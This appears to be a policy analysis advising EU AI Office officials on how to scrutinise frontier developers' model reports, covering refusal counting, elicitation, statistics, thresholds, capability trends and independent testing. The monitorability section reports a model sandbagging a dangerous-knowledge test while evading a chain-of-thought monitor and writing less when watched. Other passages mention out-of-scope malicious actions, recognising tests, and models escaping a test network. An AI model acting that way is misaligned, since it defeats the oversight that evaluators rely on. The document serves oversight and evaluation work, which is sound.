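The reader then needs to know which version of the model was tested. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters, so a test of the finished product measures the model's skill and the strength of its safeguards together. To separate the two, a sound report also gives results for a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse. It is worrying if a provider tests only the safeguarded version and cites a low score as evidence that the model lacks the skill, because the safeguards may fail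 later.

### How OpenAI counted refusals

Astra's biology results show how much can depend on this. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. It used four tests for this level and based each threshold on the scores of human experts. In an adjusted score, OpenAI counted Astra's refusals and safe, incomplete answers as successes.

| Test | Questions | Threshold | Score | Adjusted for refusals |
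|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA (published laboratory procedures) | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished procedures) | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The choice decides the result of the third test, because Astra is well below the 80% threshold if refusals count as failures and well above it if they count as successes. The two scores correspond to 38 and 54 of the 60 questions, so Astra declined about 16. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. Its method would give 38 out of 44, or about 86%.

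OpenAI's method is the most cautious of the three, and OpenAI treated Astra as High. But the adjusted scores are an upper limit, and they rise whenever a model refuses more, even if it is no more capable. OpenAI writes that Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and attributes the very large jumps in some scores mostly to safety training. The LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra: the system card, alignment and what comes next* also treats the few large jumps as likely artifacts of the adjustment, and its author lowered their estimate of Astra's abilities after seeing the biology tests.

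The test may also understate what the model can do. Astra did not answer about a quarter of the tacit knowledge questions. These were presumably the most dangerous ones, so the test is least informative about the knowledge the Office most needs to assess. An official who sees similar scores in a Model Report should ask for results from a helpful-only version of the model, which OpenAI used in its tests for the next level up.

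### How hard did the developer try?

A model's score depends heavily on how the developer runs the test. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists carefully written prompts and access to external tools among the ways to improve a model's performance after training. OpenAI calls its results a "lower bound" on Astra's potential capabilities.

In one of OpenAI's tests, the result depended on how long OpenAI let the model run. It asked Astra to break into a browser, with web access and up to 64 helper agents but no expert hints. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, so OpenAI would have recorded a failure if it had stopped the test after a day. OpenAI's experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

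The reader should therefore look for the number of attempts, the time or computing budget, the tools and software around the model, and any extra training. Ideally, the developer also shows how the score changed as the budget grew. If the score levelled off well before the limit, more effort would probably not have raised it much. If it was still rising when the test ended, it reflects the developer's budget more than the model's ability. A general statement that the developer tried various methods "where relevant" is not enough.

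The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers reported about elicitation for their leading models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described theirs in some detail. Google DeepMind, for example, reported 10 to 50 attempts in its hacking tests. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba did not mention elicitation. They may have done it without reporting it, but a reader has to treat a low score from a company that doesn't describe its elicitation as nearly worthless. xAI has signed the Code's safety chapter, so it now has to describe its elicitation to the Office.

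Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are in a test.

### What a low score can hide

A model that fails 20 dangerous tasks, with one attempt at each, may still be able to do some such tasks, though the developer's report may well conclude that it can't. If the model's true chance of success on each task is p, the chance of 20 failures is (1 − p)^20. That chance is 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%, so a model that can do one such task in seven would still score zero in about 5% of these tests. Statisticians call the 14% a one-sided 95% upper bound because it limits only how high the true rate could plausibly be.

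An attacker can also try more than once. If a model succeeds in 5% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Retrying matters most in hacking, where a failed attempt often wastes little time or money and the attacker can usually tell when one has worked. In a biology laboratory, each failure may waste weeks of work.

The two effects multiply. For tests in which the model failed every task, the table gives the upper bound on its true success rate and the chance of at least one success in ten attempts at that rate.

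| Tasks, all failed | Upper bound on success rate | Chance of success within ten attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 78% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 39% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9.5% |

So a model that scores zero out of 20 might still be likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts. These are worst cases, and the calculations assume that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success, whereas real tasks vary in difficulty. A 5% average might mean that the model always solves one task in 20 and never solves the other 19, and then ten attempts are no better than one. To distinguish these cases, the reader needs results for each task over repeated attempts. A sound report includes these and a range of uncertainty. If a report gives a score of 0% without the number of attempts, the reader should always ask how many there were.

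OpenAI warns that Astra's result on one behaviour test doesn't establish that it would respect every boundary in the real world. OpenAI gave the model extremely hard hacking tasks and placed an easier, off-limits target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of cases at its highest effort, and Astra never did. Another result in the same card supports the warning. In simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra took malicious actions outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

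### How do people score on the same test?

A score of 40% is hard to interpret without knowing what a person would score on the same test. The Gemini 2.5 Pro report compared the model's biology scores only with those of earlier Gemini models, which made the results look like ordinary progress. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications and found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. A reader who saw the expert scores would have been much more likely to consult a colleague about the results.

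The reader should check that the people and the model took the same test. On one of the six tests, the experts had to find every correct answer while Gemini had to pick only one, so the comparison favoured the model. The reader should also check who the people were and how many took part. For Astra's virology test, the comparison group was 36 virologists, who averaged 22.1%. TroubleshootingBench used 12 experts, and OpenAI set the threshold at their 80th percentile, so it depends largely on the best two or three scores. The threshold could have been several points higher or lower with a different 12 experts.

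Even a good expert baseline doesn't show how dangerous a model is. A model can beat virologists on written questions and still be of little use to a beginner who can't handle a pipette. Studies that compare beginners with and without the model's help measure the danger more directly, and a report that makes strong claims about novices ought to include one.

### Is the test too easy to show a change?

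Researchers call a test saturated when a model gets nearly everything right and the test can no longer measure improvement. The highest achievable score is sometimes well below 100%, because some questions are faulty or ambiguous.

In OpenAI's o3 report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which seemed to show no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, in which they must find all the correct answers. o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached its ceiling. An official who had seen only OpenAI's figures would have treated the report as routine. OpenAI used the harder version for Astra.

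Models now commonly saturate tests, scoring at or near the maximum. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test, even at the lowest effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspects that the score is too high because the model had already seen the flaws in training, so it built a second version from flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Building a new version is a sound response to a saturated test. It is a warning sign when a developer instead presents two scores near the maximum as evidence of little change.

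### How far is the model from the risk threshold?

OpenAI reserves its highest biology rating, "Critical", for models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without human help. Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests OpenAI used for this level, but the margins varied considerably. In a test of predicting which bat coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells, the best score was 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75. In a test of predicting which variants of a virus shell will assemble properly, Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. A simple open model scores 0.288 on this test, so Astra's score is about three quarters of the way from that model's score to the threshold.

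OpenAI set the thresholds itself, basing those for three of the four tests on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. It acknowledges that they are preliminary and expects to change them. Nobody has a better way of deciding which score on a protein test corresponds to a new kind of weapon, but a result "below the threshold" is still much less conclusive than it sounds. OpenAI also reports that Astra scored 78.05% on a test of finding bugs in OpenAI's own research experiments, below the threshold for High in AI self-improvement, but doesn't give that threshold in the text. An official should not accept a Model Report that says a score is below a threshold without stating the threshold.

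In a sound report, the developer has set the threshold before the test, explains it, and compares the gap between the score and the threshold with the uncertainty in the score. The Office is well placed to check that the threshold was set beforehand, because it receives a signatory's framework before the model's release and can compare the tiers in it with those in the Model Report. A threshold that has changed since then, or that first appears next to a result just below it, needs an explanation.

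The frameworks vary in quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. An official could use such grades to decide which companies' thresholds deserve the least trust.

### Does the conclusion follow from the scores?

The reader can test a conclusion by asking what result would have changed it. If a provider would have called the risk acceptable whatever the scores were, the scores did not affect the decision. None of the three reports from spring 2025 contained a concrete answer to this question, although Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests and OpenAI had indicative thresholds internally.

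OpenAI's reasoning for rating Astra High is easy to follow. Three of the four adjusted scores were above their thresholds, so OpenAI applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. Its reasoning against a Critical rating is weaker. All four tests measure something only loosely related to designing a pathogen. One concerns a harmless human protein, and another concerns viruses that infect bacteria. OpenAI writes that low performance on the protein test "may indicate" limited capabilities, but it concludes without hedging that Astra need not count as Critical.

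The reader should also look for evidence in the report that conflicts with its rating. SecureBio tested whether Astra could plan ways to get dangerous genetic sequences past the checks that DNA suppliers use. The helpful-only version averaged 0.728, barely above its predecessor's 0.726. But it produced the first response SecureBio had seen that earned full marks on both criteria, though SecureBio's experts doubted that the response was efficient or reliable enough to work in practice. One answer doesn't overturn a rating, but a good report would explain how the people who decided the rating weighed it.

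### What is missing?

Developers have legitimate reasons to leave things out of public reports, since a detailed account of a bioweapons test could help someone build a bioweapon. In such cases, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give the details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and include that party's statement in the report. OpenAI describes the safeguards section of the Astra card as a public summary of a fuller internal document.

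The Office shouldn't have this problem, because signatories may redact only what national security law requires. But it will have difficulty noticing what a provider never wrote down. It is a bad sign if a test in the last report is missing from this one without explanation, or if the provider gives results for only some versions of the model. OpenAI handled dropping tests well with Astra. It named the two biology tests it was retiring, gave their results one last time and explained what was wrong with them.

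The reader should also check that the document is still current. OpenAI rewrote parts of the section on Astra's behaviour six days after release, and corrected the model's scores on a health test 19 days after release because it had set up the original test wrongly. An official who has already read the first version of a Model Report can start from the changelog when the report is updated.

### When the model's reasoning is harder to monitor

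Like other recent models, Astra writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers or acts. OpenAI has a second AI model read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and many of the findings in its Astra card depend on this evidence. The card's most important finding is that this monitoring works less well for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra writes less, sometimes nothing, and leaves out more of what would reveal misbehaviour.

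Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave several models instructions about the form or content of their reasoning. Among passages of similar length, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. In one case, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question, and it described sunlight on a wooden desk before answering correctly.

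OpenAI then instructed Astra to do badly on purpose in a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the monitor caught nearly all of them. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to underperform in secret.

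This makes every low score on a test of dangerous capabilities somewhat weaker as evidence. It doesn't show that Astra held back in the real tests, because here it was following instructions. There were also limits to what it could hide. Monitors that could see its actions as well as its reasoning did much better in several of the sabotage tests, and Astra could not secretly solve maths problems that required long reasoning. But in another experiment, in which OpenAI had ordered an attack, Astra wrote less when told that a monitor was reading its reasoning, and the monitor missed more of the attacks.

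OpenAI released the model anyway. It argues that the main protection is the model's underlying alignment, meaning its tendency to do what people intend, and that Astra breaks rules less often than its predecessor. As part of the evidence, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks, and Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour. But OpenAI found the misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought, so a model whose reasoning reveals less might get fewer flags even if it behaved no better. Other tests in the card measure the model's actions directly and also favour Astra, so the argument still has support, but an official should give the 53% figure less weight than the other evidence.

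OpenAI adds that it won't accept further losses of monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that the model is aligned, but it doesn't say what the limit is. The Office could ask how OpenAI measures monitorability, what number it sets as the limit, and which person decides. The Office should also have heard about the problem on release day, because even an interim report should include this kind of news. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

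### Two proposals for better evidence

Martino Lena sees Astra as an example of a general problem. Counting refusals as successes is a choice about whether to risk overestimating or underestimating a model, but the card presents it as a matter of method. Releasing a model that is harder to monitor is a judgment about acceptable risk, which more research won't settle. Martino Lena proposes that the Office keep a public taxonomy of the steps in a model's life at which developers have to make such judgments. Providers would state what they decided at each step and on what principle. The Office could then see which companies make similar choices and which are outliers, and ask why, without prescribing the answers.

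This would suit a small team, since officials could look up how each company treats refusals instead of searching hundreds of pages. The Office could draft a first version from public documents, and Martino Lena wants the next revision of the Code to include the idea. The refusal example is less clear-cut than it looks, because a developer can largely avoid that choice by testing a version that doesn't refuse. Some judgment calls arise only because a developer took a shortcut, and in those cases the Office should ask for the better test before it asks the developer to explain its reasoning. Companies could also fill in each heading with stock phrases. And a list can include only choices that somebody has already noticed, so it would not have revealed the variable name that gave away the answer in OpenAI's protein test.

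A taxonomy would still leave the Office taking the provider's word for the results. Three AI policy and safety organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) object to this in an open letter to the European Council, the body of EU heads of state and government. Members of the European Parliament Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper joined them, as did researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, they argue that the most demanding duties in the EU's rules rest on providers' "self-declarations", and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them, for example on computing power and evaluation results. They also want the Commission to follow up its information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary, and they want the EU to support Canada's proposed international Technology Stability Board.

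The Office could begin verifying evaluation results from the documents alone. It can ask a signatory for a larger random sample of transcripts, and the Code says that one way a provider can show its results are reproducible is to hand over test data and code. With a few hundred transcripts, two or three technical staff could redo the scoring, count the refusals and crashes, and check the headline figure. They would need to draw the sample themselves from a full list of runs, or they would have to trust the provider that it was random. Rescoring would find some errors in grading or setup, but not weak elicitation, because a transcript records only what the developer tried. An outsider has to run the model to find out what it does when someone tries harder.

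## Comparing successive reports to find a trend

Some warnings appear only when an official compares a Model Report with earlier ones, so even rescoring every test in a single report can miss them. Suppose a provider has told the Office that it will treat a model as dangerous in hacking once it can do tasks that take a skilled person 60 hours. Its reports, six months apart, give figures of 4, 13 and then 40 hours. Each time, the provider correctly concludes that the model is below the limit, and to an official who reads only the third report, the margin could seem comfortable. But the figure has roughly tripled each time, and at that pace the provider's models will pass 60 hours about two months after the third report, four months before the next one.

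### How much can change between two reports

The numbers in that example are invented, but the pace comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced models. METR gives models a large set of mostly software tasks and measures each task's length by how long skilled people take to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks.

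At that rate, horizons grow by a factor of 2^(m/3.6) in m months. In the six months that can pass between a signatory's updates, they would grow about 3.2-fold, so the successor to a model with a 27-hour horizon would have a horizon of about 86 hours. In the 15 working days (about 0.69 months) by which a provider may deliver its full report late, they would grow about 14%. Far more can change in the ordinary gap between updates than during a late delivery, although the late delivery looks more like a loophole.

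That gap mattered less when horizons were growing more slowly. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, six months brought slightly less than one doubling.

The growth rate is also more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, which would put growth over six months between about 2.9-fold and 3.6-fold. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a plausible systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR may also have used stronger people on the harder tasks. This possible bias remains untested and could change the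 doubling time too.

Horizons measured on test tasks may be weak evidence about ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI and Google data on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

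Part of the explanation is probably that a computer can check answers in software and mathematics, which makes those fields easier to train for. Epoch AI, a research group, found faster progress on three of four measures of capability, all concentrated in those two fields. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, which takes judgment, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The time horizon is therefore a reasonable early signal for hacking and for AI that speeds up AI research, but a poor one for biological weapons or manipulation, so the Office needs a separate series of measurements for each.

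### What breaks a series

Finding a trend requires the same measures for successive models and for different providers, at known dates. METR's pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 gives an idea of the material involved. It relied mainly on scores for 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview with one Anthropic employee, and what METR already knew about trends and earlier models (METR, 2026). METR also had 10 business days of access to run a few tests of its own. Most of this is paperwork that the Office could demand from any provider.

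Saturated tests are the most common problem. By early 2026, METR's tasks had become so easy for the best models that METR could barely tell the models apart. Cotra gives a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it might have been hardly better than Opus 4.5 or 13 times better.

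Harder tasks solve this problem, but they take a lot of labor. If three people each attempt 40 tasks of 30 hours, they need 3,600 hours, about two years of work for one person. The new tasks also start a new series, and its first figure can't show a trend. Statisticians who track consumer prices have the same problem when they replace a product in their basket, and they solve it by recording both products' prices for the same month. A provider that replaces a test should likewise run its previous model on the new test.

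Another solution is to combine many tests into one score. Epoch AI's index assumes that a model's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the gap between the model's ability and the question's difficulty. Epoch AI can then estimate a model's score from whichever tests the model has taken. Anthropic has its own version, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Because few of those benchmarks link Anthropic's version to the public index, nobody can directly compare the two sets of scores. The Office could use Anthropic's index to track the company's models over time, but couldn't rank them against OpenAI's unless both companies also ran some of the same tests.

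Changes in elicitation can create a false trend or hide a real one. GPT-6 Astra needed 29 hours for its first successful browser attack, so a developer that gave one model a day and the next three days could report a breakthrough that came mostly from the longer time limit. Rerunning the old model under the new settings solves this as well.

Models that a company never releases leave gaps in the series. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The latest internal models rule out that explanation, and adding them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9. For a model with no release date, METR used the day most Anthropic employees got access (Brinsa (2026), *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).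 The Office could ask for that date for every model, but it may get no Model Report on a model that runs only inside an American laboratory.

Training compute once gave regulators a simpler series to track. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) explains that compute predicted capabilities fairly well while companies improved models mainly by enlarging the first stage of training, but warns that this link was weakening as they turned to other methods. Events at Anthropic in 2026 support the warning, because METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the reason for the company's acceleration.

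### Anthropic's AI research acceleration

If AI speeds up AI development, there is less time to act on any other warning. Anthropic covers this danger in risk reports it publishes under its own safety policy, separately from its duties under the Code. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low.

METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence in the report inadequate. It said Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that AI could greatly accelerate research long before fully automating it, and asked for indicators that would change earlier. Outsiders could not check much of the rest because, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*,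 Anthropic relied substantially on non-public evidence, including its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

By the time of the next report, Anthropic had changed the threshold. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic meets the version in force since July if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and if the cause is plausibly AI doing the research rather than something else, such as more compute. The new threshold is better because it can be crossed before full automation. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists changes to the dates the reports cover and to the rules on redactions. Anyone comparing the February and August reports was therefore comparing answers to somewhat different questions.

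The August report covered the period up to 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private version's figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

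METR could make this comparison because Anthropic gave it inside access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on training compute, headcount, the use of AI and benchmarks, including scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and partway through the work it dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

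METR published two documents on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early warning threshold by then. According to Brinsa, METR also suggested that describing the speed-up as "about two" would have been more informative than describing it as below two.

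The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers the following months. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. The public evidence is two lines fitted to Anthropic's index scores, one before October 2025 and one after. The second line is 1.9 times as steep, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

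Those ranges are wide, and the public evidence alone arguably doesn't establish a doubling. METR's conclusion also rests on evidence that readers can't see. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, out of concern that it could help other developers go faster. That concern is serious, since faster competitors would worsen the problem METR was studying, but METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

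METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up by October. Cotra, who had no part in the project and saw only the public version, estimated how much faster researchers' labour would have to become to double overall progress. Progress comes from compute as well as better algorithms, so a doubling requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding those improvements, and the computing power grows no faster than before, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because ideas get harder to find. In informal polls, conducted by emoji votes on Slack, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times. The polls are weak evidence and Cotra's model is very simple, but their rough agreement makes a doubling less surprising.

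Anthropic's public position changed within days. In early November it stated in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a document dated 9 November, it judged, though with uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. On 10 November it amended the prospectus to say it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, argues that both conclusions can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's whole direction. An official who read only documents about single models would have seen only the less alarming conclusion.

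### What a reader could have known in August

The public August report gave a careful reader several reasons to be suspicious. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but a blog post published the next day, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that Anthropic was less confident in that rating and that its best task-based tests had saturated. Anthropic also named a factor of two, which showed which number it was watching.

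The report also covered an unreleased model, called Model 2, which Anthropic described as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general index, a gap that Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) equates to about a month of progress. The gap was much larger on the measure closest to the danger, a test of how well models can replace Anthropic's own researchers. Model 2 scored 62.8% on that test, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the earlier Mythos Preview.

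A reader could have worked out from this that the company was near its threshold and unsure of its measurements, but not that its central estimate was just under 2 or that it thought a higher figure plausible. Anthropic's public sentence was defensible as a best guess, but "below 2" covers both 1.2 and 1.97, and only the higher figure would justify contacting the company.

The reader could have found this out without spending eleven weeks inside the company, because the private version contained the central estimate, its uncertainty and the figures behind the 1.97. For METR's other review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from the internal version and called the result relatively lightweight. Establishing how fast a company is actually moving, and why, takes much more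 access. But to notice that a public statement was hiding a close call, an official needed only to read the full document and ask for the estimate and its range, both of which the Office had had the power to demand since 2 August.

The report's coverage ended on 15 July, 118 days before Anthropic's statement of 10 November. At METR's rate, time horizons slightly more than double in that time. The decisive sentence appeared in a filing for investors, which the Code doesn't require anyone to send to the Office. Companies have strong legal reasons to be exact in such filings, so somebody at the Office should read them.

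### False alarms and missed alarms

Looking for trends produces more suspicions, and most of them will be wrong. Suppose 100 documents arrive in a year and 5 of them are truly alarming. A reader who catches 80% of the alarming ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will flag 4 of the 5, and 9 or 10 of the other 95. Fewer than a third of those 13 or 14 flags will be correct, and the reader will miss one alarming document.

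The table compares this reader with some alternatives. The two readers in the last rows are each as good as the first, and their mistakes are independent.

| Who sorts the documents | Flags | Share that are real | Alarming documents missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader, as above | 13–14 | 30% | 1 |
| A jumpier reader, who catches 95% and wrongly flags 25% | 28–29 | 17% | 0.25 |
| Two readers, and either can raise a flag | 23 | 21% | 0.2 |
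| Two readers, and both must agree | 4 | 77% | 1.8 |

The last arrangement misses more than a third of the alarming documents, although it looks the most professional because three quarters of its flags are right. Letting either reader raise a flag works far better, because the Office then catches four out of five of the alarming documents that one reader would have missed. If a first look at each flag takes ten person-days, the nine or so extra flags take about 90 person-days a year. That is under 3% of the roughly 3,340 person-days that the safety unit might have for reports, not counting the second reader's own time.

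Real readers make many of the same mistakes, so the benefit would be smaller. It would be largest if one reader judged the report on its own and the other compared it with the provider's earlier reports and its competitors' latest ones. The first reader is likely to miss the problem when every figure is acceptable but the trend is bad.

A missed alarm usually does much more harm than a false one. A false alarm takes up staff time and irritates a provider, but a missed one can leave a dangerous model in use for months, or for good if its weights are public. False alarms still do some damage, because people who repeatedly find nothing tend to look less carefully. The Office can limit this by first sending the provider a short question about an estimate and its range. That takes an afternoon to write, so little is lost if the answer reveals no problem. The Office should have a much stronger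 case before it opens a formal investigation.

A long run of false alarms wouldn't prove that the screening was bad. If only one document in 100 were alarming, the first reader would raise about 11 flags a year, and at most one would be real.

### What the Office does so far

The Office is at least following the right subjects. On 16 November it presented a stocktaking of technological developments to the AI Act's Advisory Forum, whose members represent companies and civil society. According to Uuk, the presentation covered capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The last topic was timely, because METR's findings on Anthropic had come out less than two weeks earlier. Two days after the presentation, the AI Board, which brings together the member states, also had a technological stocktaking on its agenda.

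A stocktaking describes the situation on one date, so the Office can use it to detect trends only by repeating it with the same measures and keeping the underlying figures. The record would also have to outlast the people who start it, since the Office's contract staff leave after six years at most. The Commission's Joint Research Centre would be a natural place to keep it. METR looked at one company in depth, but the Office has the advantage of receiving reports from every signatory, so it could check whether a sudden rise at one is also happening at the others.

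Outsiders could tell that nobody was comparing reports if the Office never referred to an earlier report or another company's results when questioning a provider, or if it learned from the press that a company had crossed its own threshold. The AI Board expects to meet again in early March, about three and a half months after its November meeting. On METR's figures, time horizons will have roughly doubled by then, so the change should be visible in a second stocktaking that uses the same measures.

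## Testing a model independently: access, staff and contractors

Comparing reports can show that a provider's figures are rising, but not what would happen in tests the provider didn't run. For example, a Model Report may give a low score on a hacking test, with sample transcripts that show the model stopping early. An official may suspect that more time would have raised the score, but can only find out by rerunning the test with more time. That requires a legal right to access the model, a suitable version of it, a safe place to run it, and staff who can spend several weeks on the work.

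### What a test requires

What testers can learn depends mostly on how deep their access goes.

| Access | What testers can learn | What they still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| The public product, through its programming interface (API) | How the model treats customers, and how easily users can get around its safeguards | What it could do without the safeguards |
| An API to a version without refusals or filters | How dangerous its skills are | Whether it is holding back, or has recognised the test |
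| Its internal state while it runs | Signs that it is hiding something, and how it acts when testers alter that state | What further training would bring out |
| The weights | What a thief could do with the model after retraining it | How the provider's filters and monitoring perform |

Testers can resolve most doubts about a Model Report with API access to a version of the model that does not refuse requests. Such access would probably have shown how much GPT-6 Astra knew in the biology test where OpenAI counted about 16 refusals as successes. Access to the weights allows a more thorough test, but whoever holds a copy has to protect it from theft. Testers can avoid that burden by working on the provider's machines, though the provider may then be able to watch them.

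A hacking test also needs a sealed network. In July, The Next Web reported that two OpenAI models had broken out of a secure test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A public body running such tests has to assume the model will try to get out and may be better at this than the people who built the network.

The computing power to repeat OpenAI's automated attacks on Astra's safeguards, which took 200,000 GPU-hours, would cost €400,000 at an assumed price of €2 per GPU-hour. The Office wouldn't have to repeat all the attacks, because it can concentrate on the result it doubts.

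The AI Office needs its own test questions, because a published test may measure what a model has memorised rather than its ability, as OpenAI suspected with ExploitBench. Specialists in the field being tested have to write the new questions and mark the answers, so a virologist can't do this for a hacking test.

### How much testing is enough

The UK's AI Security Institute is a useful comparison for the AI Office because its testing found a weakness that OpenAI's own test missed. In the institute's simulations, Astra took malicious actions in 12% of runs under one set of instructions, whereas OpenAI's test, which had an off-limits target, had recorded none. Stricter instructions reduced the institute's figure to 0.4%.

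A smaller test could easily have missed this. If a model misbehaves in 12% of runs, a test of 20 runs has about an 8% chance of missing the behaviour. If the rate is 0.4%, that chance rises to about 92%, and a tester needs about 750 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

Running a thousand simulations is fairly quick because many copies of a model can work at once, but reading the transcripts takes longer. At an assumed 20 minutes each, a thousand transcripts would take one person about 42 working days. A second AI model can sort the transcripts first, but somebody still has to check its judgments. Some runs also take a long time, such as Astra's 29-hour browser attack.

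Ten business days seems to be about the minimum for useful testing. METR ran only a few of its own tests on Claude Mythos 5.1 in that time, and the Code of Practice suggests at least twice as long for most risks. Neither period includes the time needed to write the tests.

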